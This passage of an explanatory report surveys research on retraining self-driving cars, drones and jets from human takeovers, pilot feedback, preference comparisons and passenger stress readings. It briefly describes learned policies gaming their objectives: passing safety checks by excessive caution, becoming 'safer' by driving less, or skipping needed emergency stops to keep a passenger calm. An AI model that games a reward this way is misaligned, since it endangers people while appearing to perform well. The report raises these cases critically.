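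In one test scene, the car braked at about 2.5 m/s² under the old policy and hit a pedestrian. Under the new policy, it started braking earlier, reached about 3.8 m/s² and nearly stopped.

A serious weakness of the test is that the other traffic replays its recorded motion. A driver who cut in on the original car will cut in again in the same way, even if the new policy has already slowed down or moved over. Real drivers would react, which could make the situation safer or more dangerous. The recorded drivers were also reacting to the original car, including the supervisor's correction, so their movements may no longer make sense when the new policy does something else.

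The listed checks also don't measure whether the car made reasonable progress, so an overly cautious policy could score well. Ren and colleagues report no road test or release of the updated policy, although they describe the method as suitable for over-the-air updates. The full method still failed in 108 scenes. Because every scene came from a takeover, that failure rate is weak evidence of how the policy would perform in ordinary driving.

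### Learning from pairs of actions

The scorer learns from unpaired feedback, because it receives a judgement on one path without a named better one. Most preference learning uses pairs. Given a situation x, a preferred action y⁺ and a rejected action y⁻, a common model gives the probability of that preference as

P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻) = σ(β[g(x, y⁺) − g(x, y⁻)])

Here g is the score the network gives an action, β sets how much a difference in scores matters, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If β times the difference is 2, the probability is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the choices people made become likely.

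Direct preference optimisation, a technique first developed for language models, trains the driving policy directly on pairs of actions. It makes the policy more likely to choose the preferred action and less likely to choose the rejected one, and nobody has to write a reward function. A takeover provides such a pair, with the driver's action as the preferred one and the software's as the rejected one.

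In *CoReVLA*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2025) collected such pairs in a virtual-reality simulator. Their policy was a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and can describe the scene in words as well as drive. When the policy crashed or got stuck, the simulator replayed the scene while a safety driver watched through a headset and took over if a hazard developed. The system saved the images, the policy's and driver's actions, and where the driver was looking.

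In one scene, a pedestrian stepped out from behind roadside plants. The original policy accelerated because it detected nothing in the road, but the driver slowed on reaching the plants, before anyone was visible. After training, the policy also slowed in a different test scene where a stopped vehicle hid a pedestrian. A policy would take much longer to learn this caution from a penalty for collisions, because nearly all drives past roadside plants end without a collision.

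The share of test routes that Fang and colleagues' policy completed without a violation rose from 20% to 50%, but the test set, Dev10, was small. If it has ten routes, as its name suggests, the increase was from two routes to five. The safety drivers were also supervising scenes in which the policy had already failed, so they may have been more alert than an owner driving home from work.

In *TakeAD*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test, but a computer program took over instead of a human. The program had perfect information about the simulated traffic and took control for two seconds if it predicted a collision or if its steering differed too much from the policy's. The policy first learned to copy these corrections, with the new data added to the old as in DAgger. It then trained on pairs of actions in which the program's action was preferred and the policy's most likely action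 was rejected.

Combining copying with preference training worked better than either alone. The starting success rate on 220 routes was 25.4%. Copying alone raised it to 29.8%, preference training alone to 33.2%, and the combination to 34.9%. Liu and colleagues explain that copying makes the right action more likely but doesn't suppress the wrong one enough, while preference training works poorly if the policy starts out giving the right action very little probability.

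They repeated the process with new takeovers, and the success rate reached 40.8% by the fourth round, then levelled off. The researchers attributed this to the underlying network, which could detect a traffic light but not its colour. More corrections at red lights won't help much if the policy can't distinguish red from green. A car that drives past flashing lights at a railway crossing could have the same problem, and its takeovers alone might not show whether it failed to detect the lights or responded to them wrongly.

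These results are also an optimistic guide to human feedback because the expert is a computer program that reacts by a fixed rule and never gets distracted. Even with perfect information, the expert completed only 83.5% of the test routes.

### Paired or unpaired?

Ren and colleagues chose unpaired feedback because a real takeover doesn't provide a fair comparison of two long paths. The car never finishes the software's path, and the person's path may be poor if they took over late. Pairing the two trains the policy to treat the late correction as a good example.

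When the researchers trained their scorer with paired comparisons instead of the takeover loss, the resulting policy passed 76.3% of the test scenes. The matching loss alone gave 77.2%, so paired feedback was slightly worse than no preference feedback. Their unpaired method gave 81.4%. This experiment tests one adaptation of the idea behind TakeAD, not TakeAD itself, which also compares immediate steering, throttle and brake commands. Pairs make more sense for those commands, because whether to brake right now is a much narrower question than which six-second path is better.

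TakeVLA, a newer method from several of TakeAD's researchers, takes a different approach to the moments before the takeover. Ren and colleagues say it adds language-based training about those moments, then uses reinforcement learning in imagined versions of the scene.

Ratings can capture problems that wouldn't make a supervisor take over, such as a car stopping uncomfortably close to a pedestrian. In their pedestrian-crossing study, Fox and Ludvig used people's judgements to adjust the reward for separate features of the car's behaviour, and people's opinion of the car improved greatly at first. The simulation was simple, so the result is better evidence for the procedure than for any particular rule for real streets.

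Ratings can also correct the reward estimate directly. In *PORF-DDPG*, people drew on their driving experience to roughly rate how accurate a learned reward was, and the system gradually improved the reward. The researchers tried this in virtual and real environments. Rough ratings take less effort to give than a demonstration, but they provide less information about what the car should do instead.

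### Using a takeover to find the hard cases

A developer can also use a takeover mainly to find a hard scene, then use a simulator to generate the training data. Cao, Li and colleagues (*Autonomous Driving Policy Continual Learning With One-Shot Disengagement Case*, 2022) proposed a policy that improves automatically after a single takeover. They argued that fixing each case by hand takes engineers a lot of work and may add rules that conflict with other driving functions. DRARL, a related method that Ren and colleagues cite, first identifies the likely reason for the takeover and then generates similar scenes.

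The bus method creates safe and unsafe versions of each of its 756 cases. To make a safe version, the computer slightly changes the bus's position, heading or speed, or removes road users who don't affect the bus's decision. To make an unsafe version, it might insert a slow vehicle ahead or push the bus towards a collision. The policy learns to represent the original scene as similar to the safe version and different from the unsafe one, which is called contrastive learning.

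*DTCCL* still trains the policy to copy the human correction in the original scenes and the safe versions. The policy doesn't copy actions from the unsafe versions, because the recorded driving no longer makes sense after the computer has changed the traffic.

On more than 2,500 scenes from past takeovers, the bus policy's overall score was 44.6 before the update, 51.5 after direct copying and 69.7 with the full method. Nearly all the improvement came from keeping a safer time margin to other road users and getting further along the route. The score for avoiding collisions rose only from 94.6 to 96.5, and comfort fell slightly. The researchers don't say whether the test scenes excluded the 756 training cases, so the policy may have been tested partly on scenes it was trained on.

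*World Engine* (2026) finds a policy's failures without needing takeovers. It runs the trained policy through ordinary driving recordings and flags any scene where the planned path hits something or leaves the road. It then rebuilds these scenes, varies how the surrounding traffic behaves, and trains the policy further on them by reinforcement learning. The reward covers safety, comfort and progress. A penalty for moving too far from the original policy helps preserve its everyday driving.

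On a public set of rare, dangerous four-second scenes, the original policy avoided collisions and stayed on the road 73.7% of the time. Further training on ordinary recordings lowered this to 69.6%, and training on fixed recordings of rare scenes left it almost unchanged at 73.4%. Training on interactive scenes with varied traffic raised it to 88.9%. Training on artificial replays without interaction reached 87.2%, but the cars made much less progress. That policy had become safer partly by driving less, which a test based only on collisions would not show.

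This method finds only failures that its engineers have defined. It can overlook a missed right turn, which is neither a collision nor a departure from the road, yet navigation was the largest category of takeover in Ren's data. A supervisor can also object to an uncomfortable gap that no rule flags, but a simulator can find failures that the supervisor never noticed. The two methods should work well together, particularly since *World Engine* acknowledges that its hand-written reward may miss some human preferences.

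In *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026), a policy with full information learns to drive by trial and error instead of by copying human paths. It trains in simulations whose roads and traffic come from real driving recordings. A second policy that uses only cameras learns from the first policy's paths. On the nuPlan benchmark, the first policy scored higher than a replay of the original human drives, so human driving is not the upper limit for a policy trained this way, at least by a simulator's scoring rules.

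### From a retrained policy to the fleet

More training can also make a policy worse. *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* calls this a safety concern and proposes a method meant to guarantee that no update reduces performance. As a simpler check, the bus developers test each new policy on ordinary scenes and past takeovers, and keep the old policy if the new one fails. This can catch known types of regression, but it is far from proof that an update is safe.

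Repeated updates are particularly difficult. TakeAD improved for four rounds, but several rounds of *World Engine* tended to destabilise its smaller policy, which had 58 million adjustable numbers. The researchers suspected that the policy was too small to absorb new corrections without disturbing what it had already learned. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that developers still mostly use feedback as a fixed dataset for one stage of training. The continual cycle of driving, correction and release is therefore more an aim than an established practice in the published research.

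Companies describe their update cycles in broad terms. Motional, a robotaxi developer, says its "Continuous Learning Framework" improves its technology "with every mile driven" and uses cloud software to label recorded sensor data. In Singapore, a safety driver's duties include giving feedback on the vehicle's performance, according to CNA's *Autonomous vehicle safety operators debunk misconceptions* (2026). The question on Brown's Tesla touchscreen after the railway crossing is another way to collect feedback, in this case the driver's reason for a takeover. None of these accounts shows how much a particular correction changed the next version of the software.

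*World Engine* reports the most detailed production results, from Huawei's driving system, which is installed in more than a million vehicles. The update started from a policy trained on over 80,000 hours of driving. In simulation, it reduced collisions in rare cut-in scenes by 45.5%, collisions with pedestrians and cyclists in rare scenes by 15.8%, and collisions with moving objects in ordinary scenes by 13.2%. These tests ran on the computer hardware used in the car, which makes them more realistic than tests of the policy alone.

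The researchers then drove about 200 km in Shanghai, in two daytime runs and one at night. The updated policy needed no takeovers, while the old policy needed one, after it tried to accelerate while another car was merging in front. The result is encouraging, but the policies differed by only one takeover. If the old policy needs a takeover every 200 km on average, it would still have about a 37% chance of driving that distance without one.

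## How does human feedback shape flight systems?

Researchers have trained drones and simulated jets on pilots' corrections and judgements, using much the same methods as for cars. But on airliners, a pilot's complaint changes the control software only if engineers investigate it, rewrite the code and get a regulator's approval, which can take years. Experimental fighters fall in between, because learned policies fly them but engineers decide what to do with the pilots' comments.

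### Correcting a drone among trees

DAgger's early successes were in video games. *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) tested it on a 420-gram quadcopter flying through woods with one cheap camera. The drone moved forward at a fixed speed, and the policy chose only how fast to move left or right, which it calculated as a weighted sum of image measurements such as edges, texture and apparent motion.

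Training took three rounds. The pilot flew the drone in the first. After that, the drone flew itself while the pilot moved a joystick to show what it should be doing. The computer recorded these commands but didn't carry them out. Because the drone didn't respond to the joystick, the pilot often turned too hard. The researchers therefore added a line to the video showing roughly where each command would take the drone. The pilot also reacted late when the drone swerved, so they replayed the video at a third of its speed and recorded the corrections afterwards, with slower replay needed for faster flights.

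In an indoor test with fake trees, after three rounds the pilot no longer had to step in. Outdoors, the drone flew about 50 metres between failures in a park and about 40 metres in dense forest, which took less than half a minute at its forest speed of 1.5 metres a second. The pilot who taught it managed about 80 metres in the same forest, roughly twice as far.

More corrections would not have fixed many of the remaining failures. In the park, 29% happened because the camera's view was too narrow, such as when the drone dodged one tree and slid sideways into another. Another 32% involved branches, leaves and other obstacles that were hard to see, and the pilot couldn't always see these on the video either.

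### Demonstrations first, then interventions

*Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction* (2018) proposed changing the person's role as the policy improves. The person first demonstrates the task, then intervenes when the policy goes wrong, and later only evaluates its behaviour. The system estimates the reward from all three kinds of feedback, and reinforcement learning uses that estimate to improve the policy.

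*Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018) tested the first two stages in a simulator. Four people taught a quadcopter to land within half a metre of the centre of a small platform. Some policies learned from demonstrations alone, some from interventions alone, and some from half of each. The computer retrained the policy while the person was still flying, so a correction could affect the drone's behaviour almost at once.

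After 20 training flights, the method combining demonstrations and interventions landed successfully 90.25% of the time, compared with 76.25% for demonstrations alone. It also used 38% fewer recorded human actions. At the simulator's rate of 10.5 actions a second, it needed about two and a half minutes of human flying instead of four. Interventions alone did worst, because the policy started out behaving randomly and had no example of a normal landing to learn from.

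Ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarded only for a successful landing, still failed after 1,000 flights when it had to manage all four controls. It succeeded when the researchers fixed the rate of descent so that it controlled only pitch and roll. Human examples seem to help most when useful rewards are rare, although four participants are too few to show how much the result depends on the teacher. *Integrating Behavior Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance* (2019) studied the reinforcement learning stage, again in simulation, with a drone that had to land in gusty wind and received its reward only at the end of the flight.

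### Learning from comparisons between flights

Demonstrations and interventions require someone who can fly the manoeuvre, but judging a flight is easier. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) points out that experts can recognise good handling but can't directly express why it is good. In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) used comparisons to capture this knowledge in a simplified simulation of a fast jet that had to join another aircraft's path, chase an erratic target or approach a runway.

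First, the software flies the task, and an evaluator compares the new flight with several earlier ones, choosing the one they prefer from each pair. Bewley and colleagues used 1,000 comparisons across 200 flights, or about five per flight.

To fit a reward, the computer then gives each flight a score and adjusts the scores to match the choices, as with pairs of driving actions. A score for a whole flight doesn't show which moments were good, so the computer builds a "reward tree", a set of yes-or-no questions about 30 measurements such as altitude, roll and distance to the other aircraft. The answers for each moment of a flight lead to one endpoint, or leaf. Each leaf's reward is the average score per time step of the flights that reached it, weighted by how long each flight spent there.

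Suppose one 20-step flight scores −10 and another scores −50, or −0.5 and −2.5 per step. If the better flight spends six steps in a leaf and the worse one spends two, the leaf's reward is (6 × −0.5 + 2 × −2.5)/8, or −1. The computer repeatedly adds the question that leaves the fewest choices wrongly predicted, then removes questions that contribute little.

The software then uses the tree to train the policy. In this experiment, the policy was a planner with a learned model of how the jet moves. It predicted the results of 20 sequences of ten actions, kept the best five and tried variations on them, repeating the process for a total of ten rounds. It carried out the first action of its final plan and then planned again. Each completed flight was sent back for comparison, and the computer rebuilt the tree.

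Finally, engineers inspect the reward. The best tree for the chase had 17 leaves, and one gave a very low reward for flying below an altitude of 50. The researchers traced this rule to 49 comparisons in which the evaluator preferred the flight that stayed higher. The trained jet broke the altitude limit in only eight of 500 flights.

The inspection also revealed two mistakes. The evaluator wanted the jet to stay 20 units from its target, but the smallest distance in any of the tree's questions was 43.3. One leaf also gave a high reward for being far away because of a single moment in a flight that was good overall. Both errors would be much harder to find in a neural network. However, the trees performed slightly worse than the neural networks. On a scale where 0 means performing as well as a system trained on the evaluator's true standard and 1 means performing as well as random flying,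 the typical tree scored between 0.04 and 0.12 on the three tasks, while the neural networks scored between −0.03 and 0.014.

But these experiments used formulas in place of pilots to judge the flying. Bewley and colleagues wrote one for each task because collecting so many preferences from pilots would have been expensive and hard to organise. They also made the formulas choose wrongly at random, and learning held up until about 20% of the choices were wrong. Real pilots may be harder to learn from because they can disagree consistently. If half of them prefer a quick response and half prefer a smooth one, collecting more comparisons won't settle which the jet should learn.

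Researchers have used preference learning on real aircraft, though only small ones. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained policies in simulation, then used them to fly loops and a vertical figure of eight with a 220-gram drone. Their system trains several reward networks and encourages the policy to try manoeuvres on which the networks disagree, so that new comparisons will be more informative.

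Merk and colleagues also found that engineers' hand-written rewards matched human judgement only 60.7% of the time, when guessing would match it about 50% of the time. This is a strong reason to ask people for feedback. It also weakens the paper's main performance result. The new method reached 88.4% of the performance of a policy trained directly on a hand-written reward, but that reward is a poor measure of what people like.

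Other recent work on jets copies expert flying. *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used real pilot data from Turkish Aerospace to teach aerobatics to a simulated jet trainer. It warns that the pilot's example must show exactly the flying that is wanted, because the model will reproduce it. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) reproduced a demanding combat manoeuvre from 30 expert flights, but left checking the models against real flight data to future work.

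### Test pilots and the X-62A

The best-known full-size experiments use the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School. In 2023, under the Air Combat Evolution programme, AI flew it in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off. Shield AI, one of several companies involved, trained its policies by reinforcement learning in millions of simulated dogfights a day, according to its *Autonomy for the World*.

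After each flight, test pilots told the engineers whether the AI's decisions were sensible and predictable. On early flights, the pilots found that the AI closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They recommended limiting its closing speed according to the distance to the target, and the engineers added this rule of thumb as a constraint in training. Shield AI says precision and safety improved immediately, but gives no figures.

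In this example, the pilots explained what was wrong and the engineers turned the explanation into a rule. One good explanation can correct thousands of simulated fights, so it is much more efficient than a single takeover. But it depends on the pilots being able to say what bothered them and on the engineers turning that into the right rule.

The Air Force Research Laboratory reported that engineers could swap the aircraft's autonomy programs in minutes, and that pilots sometimes tested two within hours of each other. Kohler (2024) reported more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. That figure covers changes made for any reason, so it doesn't measure the effect of pilots' feedback.

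Pilots also helped tune a safety system for the same aircraft. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, built a runtime monitor that gradually takes control as the jet approaches a limit, such as a minimum altitude. It sends the controls

(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh)

where h is the remaining safety margin and β sets how late the monitor steps in. Far from the limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. At the limit, λ is 1 and the backup, a level 180-degree turn, takes over. The engineers tuned the turn using simulations and pilots' comments on how it felt. In September 2024, the system completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, although the measured g-force overshot briefly by fractions of a g. Those flights tested the monitor with a human at the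 controls, not an AI.

In 2025, test pilot students took a larger part in development. According to Aerospace America, they worked with Lockheed Martin on AI that dodges simulated missiles. They watched the AI policies from a simulator cockpit, then tested at least five of them in about half a dozen X-62A flights. Some manoeuvres were unfamiliar to the pilots. In one, the AI turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which left the crew floating out of their seats. A pilot might reasonably rate that badly, but the manoeuvre could still be a good way for an uncrewed aircraft to evade a missile.

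*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) listed the lack of real sensors as a limitation of the X-62A's tests. D'Urso's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reported that in April 2026, AI used live data from an infrared sensor to make 27 intercepts over eight flights. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* described a parallel programme that tested rules to stop the AI from exceeding limits set by its users.

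AI has since flown a standard F-16 fighter, converted under a programme called VENOM. DARPA (2026), the US defence research agency, announced the test flights in July 2026. A pilot monitors the AI and can take control with a switch. The converted jets will next be used to test several AI agents for combat beyond visual range. In the announcement, DARPA doesn't explain how the pilots' judgements will affect the AI's training.

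### How feedback reaches certified aircraft

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb, descend or level off. Engineers wrote its rules largely by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, they specified how aircraft are likely to move and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer used this to work out the best advice. Expert judgement thus shaped the certified software, which does not learn in flight.

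The cost model gives a very high cost to a near-collision and much smaller costs to alerting the pilot, strengthening an instruction or reversing it. For each situation s, the computer finds the advice a with the lowest expected total cost:

J(s) = min over a of [C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′)]

Here C is the immediate cost, P is the probability of reaching the next situation s′, and J(s′) is the lowest expected cost from s′ onward. The computer works backwards from the moment the aircraft would meet and stores the results in a table. In flight, the system estimates the current situation and looks up the advice for it in the table.

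Suppose engineers set the penalty for a near-collision at 1,000 and the penalty for an alert at 1 (both numbers are invented). An alert is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk of a near-collision by more than 0.1 percentage points. If pilots say the system alerts too often, engineers can raise the alert penalty to 2, which doubles that threshold to 0.2 points. This removes some nuisance alerts but also delays or removes some useful ones.

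Developers therefore ran each version through very many simulated encounters, and specialists reviewed the safety results and judged whether the advice would make sense to pilots and air traffic controllers. When the advice was poor, engineers changed the penalties or the model and recomputed the table. The US Federal Aviation Administration began flight tests in 2013, and revisions continued until the standard for the airliner version came out in 2018.

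Once an aircraft is in service, feedback comes from recordings and reports. International standards require airlines to run flight-data monitoring programmes for their larger aeroplanes. Software searches the recordings for events such as a steep descent close to the ground, and analysts look for patterns across many flights. The recordings show what the aircraft did, while a pilot's report can explain why it happened, such as the crew misreading a display. Confidential reporting systems, such as the one NASA has run since 1976, encourage pilots to admit mistakes they might otherwise hide.

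Most findings lead an airline to change its training or procedures. If the equipment seems to be at fault, the airline reports it to the manufacturer, whose engineers have to reproduce the problem, design a change, test it and get it approved. TCAS went through this process. One of its spoken instructions, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", was meant to make pilots climb or descend more slowly, but monitoring showed that some did the opposite. Version 7.1 replaced it with "Level off, level off". The standard for that version came out in 2008, and European rules required existing aircraft to have it by December 2015.

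### Why there is less evidence from flight

There is much less evidence for aircraft than for cars that human feedback improves learned policies. Ren and colleagues could use thousands of takeovers from production cars. In the X-62A's dogfights, the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off, which is encouraging for safety but left the engineers no emergency takeovers to learn from. Airline pilots often disconnect the autopilot, but usually just because they want to land by hand.

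Trials also take a lot of preparation. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) required engineers to plan and simulate every scenario before flight-testing a neural-network controller on a Learjet or an F-16. The aircraft had to stay well inside its normal limits, with a safety pilot aboard. These precautions make sense, but they keep the controller away from the unplanned situations where it would learn most from a correction.

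Flight software also faces stricter approval. A carmaker can retrain a driver-assistance policy and send it to customers over the air, but aviation regulators expect developers to show how flight software will behave before it enters service. A developer that retrained an airliner's controller on last month's pilot corrections would have to do this again for the new version.

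## Why might human feedback make these systems more dependable?

Avižienis and colleagues define four standard means of making a system dependable, and the case for human feedback draws on all of them. Fault prevention keeps faults out of a system, and fault tolerance avoids failures when faults are present. Fault removal reduces the number and severity of faults, and fault forecasting estimates how many remain and what they are likely to cause.

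At Xing's railway crossing, braking was a form of fault tolerance, and retraining the software would be fault removal. Fault prevention would have meant teaching the car about flashing lights before anyone bought it, and fault forecasting would mean estimating how many other crossings the software will get wrong. Prevention and tolerance make a service trustworthy, while removal and forecasting give people grounds for trusting it. A developer needs both pairs because dependability, by definition, requires trust to be justified.

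### Judgement that nobody wrote down

Good drivers know many things that no engineer has put into a rule or a reward. Emami and colleagues mention that Google's self-driving cars had trouble with cyclists on fixed-gear bikes at stop signs. These cyclists can balance in place by rocking slightly, and software can misclassify each small movement as the start of a crossing, whereas a human driver sees that the cyclist is waiting.

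*Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* describes human involvement as particularly useful when a reward is hard or impossible to define, as it often is for good driving. In *Human-in-the-loop Learning for Safe Exploration through Anomaly Prediction and Intervention* (2022), Rajendran, Espinoza and colleagues want to build people's understanding of "the complex notion of safety" into the policy. Emami and colleagues add that people know local customs and can use their intuition in situations that the training data barely covers.

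Feedback given before release is a form of fault prevention, because the person fills a gap that the designers would otherwise have left in the policy. People can also use their judgement to plan the training. In a drone experiment by Braathen and colleagues, described in Emami's survey, an expert divided the training into ten levels with a growing range of obstacles, so the drone first learned to fly in simple surroundings.

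The argument holds only if people's judgement is good and shows in the feedback they give. A driver, for example, may slow down because a cyclist is about to set off, or out of caution beside one who is clearly waiting, and the two can look the same in a log. People also have to agree enough for a policy to learn consistent behaviour.

Emami and colleagues extend the argument to unavoidable accidents, which they think require moral reasoning that current models lack. This supports asking people about such choices in advance better than it supports takeovers, since a driver with half a second left before a crash has little time for moral reasoning.

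### Finding the weak spots

Test tracks and simulators mostly contain situations that engineers thought of. Takeovers happen wherever the software runs into trouble on real roads, so they can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. Avižienis and colleagues count repair during use as fault removal, and their examples of maintenance include reloading software remotely, which is how a carmaker sends out a retrained policy. The best evidence for this argument is that Ren and colleagues improved simulated driving by training on takeovers.

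Fault removal works only if the takeover reflects a real fault and the recording contains enough information to diagnose it. The repair must also avoid adding new faults. Avižienis and colleagues treat maintenance as a development process, so developers can make the same kinds of mistakes in a repair as in the original design.

Takeovers can also help with forecasting, since a falling takeover rate suggests that fewer faults remain. This assumes that supervisors keep catching the same share of errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet's software makes 100 dangerous errors in a million kilometres and the supervisors catch 99. After an update, it makes ten, but the supervisors have come to expect less trouble and catch nine. Takeovers have fallen by 91%, but one error still gets through every million kilometres.

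### Preventing harm while the system learns

Reinforcement learning needs trial and error, and on a road some errors kill people. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues observe that a person who is always ready to step in can prevent harmful mistakes during training. The person makes the system fault-tolerant by keeping the policy's many remaining faults from causing accidents. The simulated tests by Li and colleagues, described earlier, showed how many collisions this can prevent.

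The person has to notice the danger and act in time, and a correction has to be able to avert it. Saunders and colleagues also describe constant human oversight as "prohibitively expensive for current algorithms", which need a great deal of practice. They therefore trained a second program on the person's interventions to block dangerous actions in the person's place. Such a program reduces the human oversight needed, but it may not recognise a danger unlike any the person has blocked.

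Wasif and colleagues describe human intervention as a complement to training methods that enforce safety constraints mathematically. This division of labour seems sensible, because engineers can write down a minimum distance to the car ahead as a constraint, and a human supervisor can then concentrate on dangers that are harder to specify.

### Following change across a fleet

A driving policy that was correct can become faulty without any change to the software, for example when a city replaces a junction with a roundabout. Bacciu and colleagues argue that traditional training on a fixed dataset can't adapt smoothly to such changes. They propose continual learning, in which a model takes in new information while keeping what it has already learned. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) suggests that real-time human feedback can also help vehicles adapt quickly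 to unexpected situations.

Correcting a system through human feedback while it is in use is a form of fault removal. It is useful only if the system avoids catastrophic forgetting, in which new lessons erase old ones. The system also has to adapt only to lasting changes in driving conditions, or a car will learn a habit from a week of roadworks and then have to unlearn it. Fast adaptation leaves little time for checking, so Bacciu and colleagues proposed detecting a deteriorating model early and replacing it with a certified one.

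Fixing a fault does more for safety when the fix reaches many vehicles. A carmaker can apply the lesson from one takeover to every car it has sold, whereas a human driver who learns from a near miss improves only their own driving. Emami and colleagues mention that Waymo recalled vehicles after two of them hit the same tow truck within minutes. One software change can correct a fault like that in every car. But the case also shows a disadvantage of identical software, since two human drivers would be unlikely to make the same unusual mistake minutes apart. A bad correction would also reach every car, so the benefit depends on careful testing before release and on the correction suiting roads far from where the takeover happened.

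In federated learning, cars learn from one another without uploading their recordings. Each car trains a model on its own data and sends only the model to a central computer, which combines it with the others. Chronis, Tserpes and Varlamis (2023) found in *Autonomous Vehicle Systems in Intelligent Interconnected Transportation Networks* that this reduced the time needed to train a model that adapts the driving to the person in the car.

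### Difficulties that supporters accept

Rajendran, Espinoza and colleagues (2021) reviewed this field in *Human-in-the-Loop Learning Methods Toward Safe DL-Based Autonomous Systems*, a paper for the workshops of SAFECOMP, a computer safety conference. They thought that involving people in training could play a crucial role in reducing some of the safety problems of deep learning. They also cautioned that the data people provide differs from what the system meets later, that keeping a person involved throughout a long training phase is expensive, and that people are imperfect at handling unforeseen circumstances and defining safer policies.

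People's unwritten judgement is supposed to be most valuable in situations that nobody planned for, but it may be unreliable in some of them. People cope well with many odd scenes, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. But an unfamiliar spin in a jet may be as far outside the pilot's experience as it is outside the policy's training.

Emami and colleagues warn that human involvement slows training and can introduce bias. They suggest using programs that simulate people, but note that such programs don't behave like real people and can give different results. Using them also undermines much of the argument for human feedback, because if engineers could write a program with human judgement, they could install it in the car. The exception is a program like the expert in TakeAD, which relied on perfect information that no real car has.

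### TEACHING's loop from stress to driving style

The EU's TEACHING project, which ran from January 2020 to June 2023, combined several of these arguments in one design. According to SWForum, it aimed to make autonomous systems safer and more dependable, with pilot projects in driving and aviation. It started from "humanistic intelligence", the idea of placing a person inside the feedback loop of a computer process.

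Bacciu and colleagues preferred implicit feedback partly because repeated questions put users off. They also wanted to measure people's reactions without distracting them, which is important if the person is supposed to be watching the road. They judged distress the most promising state to measure. More sensors usually make the estimate more accurate, but also make the system more intrusive. Bacciu and colleagues acknowledged that people find it hard to describe their own state, so researchers have no firm answer to check an estimate against.

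De Caro, Bano and colleagues (2022), in *AI-as-a-Service Toolkit for Human-Centered Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, built the loop in the CARLA driving simulator:

1. Two electrodes on the person's fingers measure how well the skin conducts electricity, which increases with sweat.
2. A small neural network turns the readings into a continuous estimate of stress.
3. A reinforcement learning program predicts how the car's behaviour will affect that stress and picks a conservative, normal or aggressive driving profile. The profiles differ in settings such as maximum speed, acceleration and steering angle.
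4. The car drives with the chosen profile, the person reacts, and the electrodes measure the reaction.

The network in step 2 is an echo state network, which suits the small computers in cars because most of it needs no training. If u(t) is the sensor reading at time t, the network updates its memory x(t) and its stress estimate y(t) with

x(t) = tanh(P u(t) + R x(t − 1)) and y(t) = W x(t)

The numbers in P and R are random and stay fixed, so training changes only W. This makes federated learning unusually reliable. Averaging models from different cars doesn't normally guarantee a good result. Here, if d(t) is the correct stress level in the training data, the best W is BA⁻¹, where A is the sum of x(t)x(t)ᵀ over all the data and B is the sum of d(t)x(t)ᵀ. (In practice, developers add a small term to keep the calculation stable.) Each car can compute its own two sums, and a central computer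 can add them up and calculate exactly the W it would have found by pooling everyone's recordings. This guarantee wouldn't apply to a deep driving policy like the one in Ren's production cars.

Stress is a better measure of comfort than of danger. A sleeping passenger shows no distress as the car approaches a train, and a necessary emergency stop may greatly distress a passenger who is awake. A program that could choose any action and was rewarded only for keeping the passenger calm might learn to avoid such stops. Bacciu and colleagues wanted to keep distress low "while driving within safety limits", but those limits have to be based on something other than the stress reading.

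### What the project showed

There is some evidence that the measuring half of the loop can work. In *Prediction of Driver's Stress Affection in Simulated Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, De Caro, Gallicchio and colleagues (2023) exposed people to different stressful events in simulated drives, and their model detected reactions linked to those events. This was closer to the intended use than the 2022 demonstration, whose network was trained on WESAD, a public dataset of people under stress in a laboratory.

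*TEACHING Platform for Human-Centric Autonomous Applications* (De Caro, Chronis and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version of the system. The program that picks the driving profile now considers the car's surroundings as well as the person's stress, and it keeps learning because people differ in how much stress they tolerate. The researchers ran one copy on a small embedded computer and another on an ordinary one, and both switched between the three driving profiles. They simulated the driving in CARLA and the mobile network with other software.

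These demonstrations show that engineers can connect the parts and run them on modest hardware. Neither the 2022 nor the 2024 paper reports how much the passengers' stress fell, or compares collisions with and without the feedback.

CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the official summary of the project's final two years, lists more than 65 scientific papers and an adaptive cruise control that adjusts to people's reactions. For aviation, it describes tools for building "cyber-blackboxes" that monitor an aircraft, anticipate problems and propose solutions to the pilot. It reports no measured safety improvement for cars or aircraft. In CORDIS's *Developing AI that takes human needs into account*, project coordinator Davide Bacciu called use in cars a medium- to long-term aspiration because of regulatory and technical hurdles, and saw more immediate potential in manufacturing.

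### Four places for the AI

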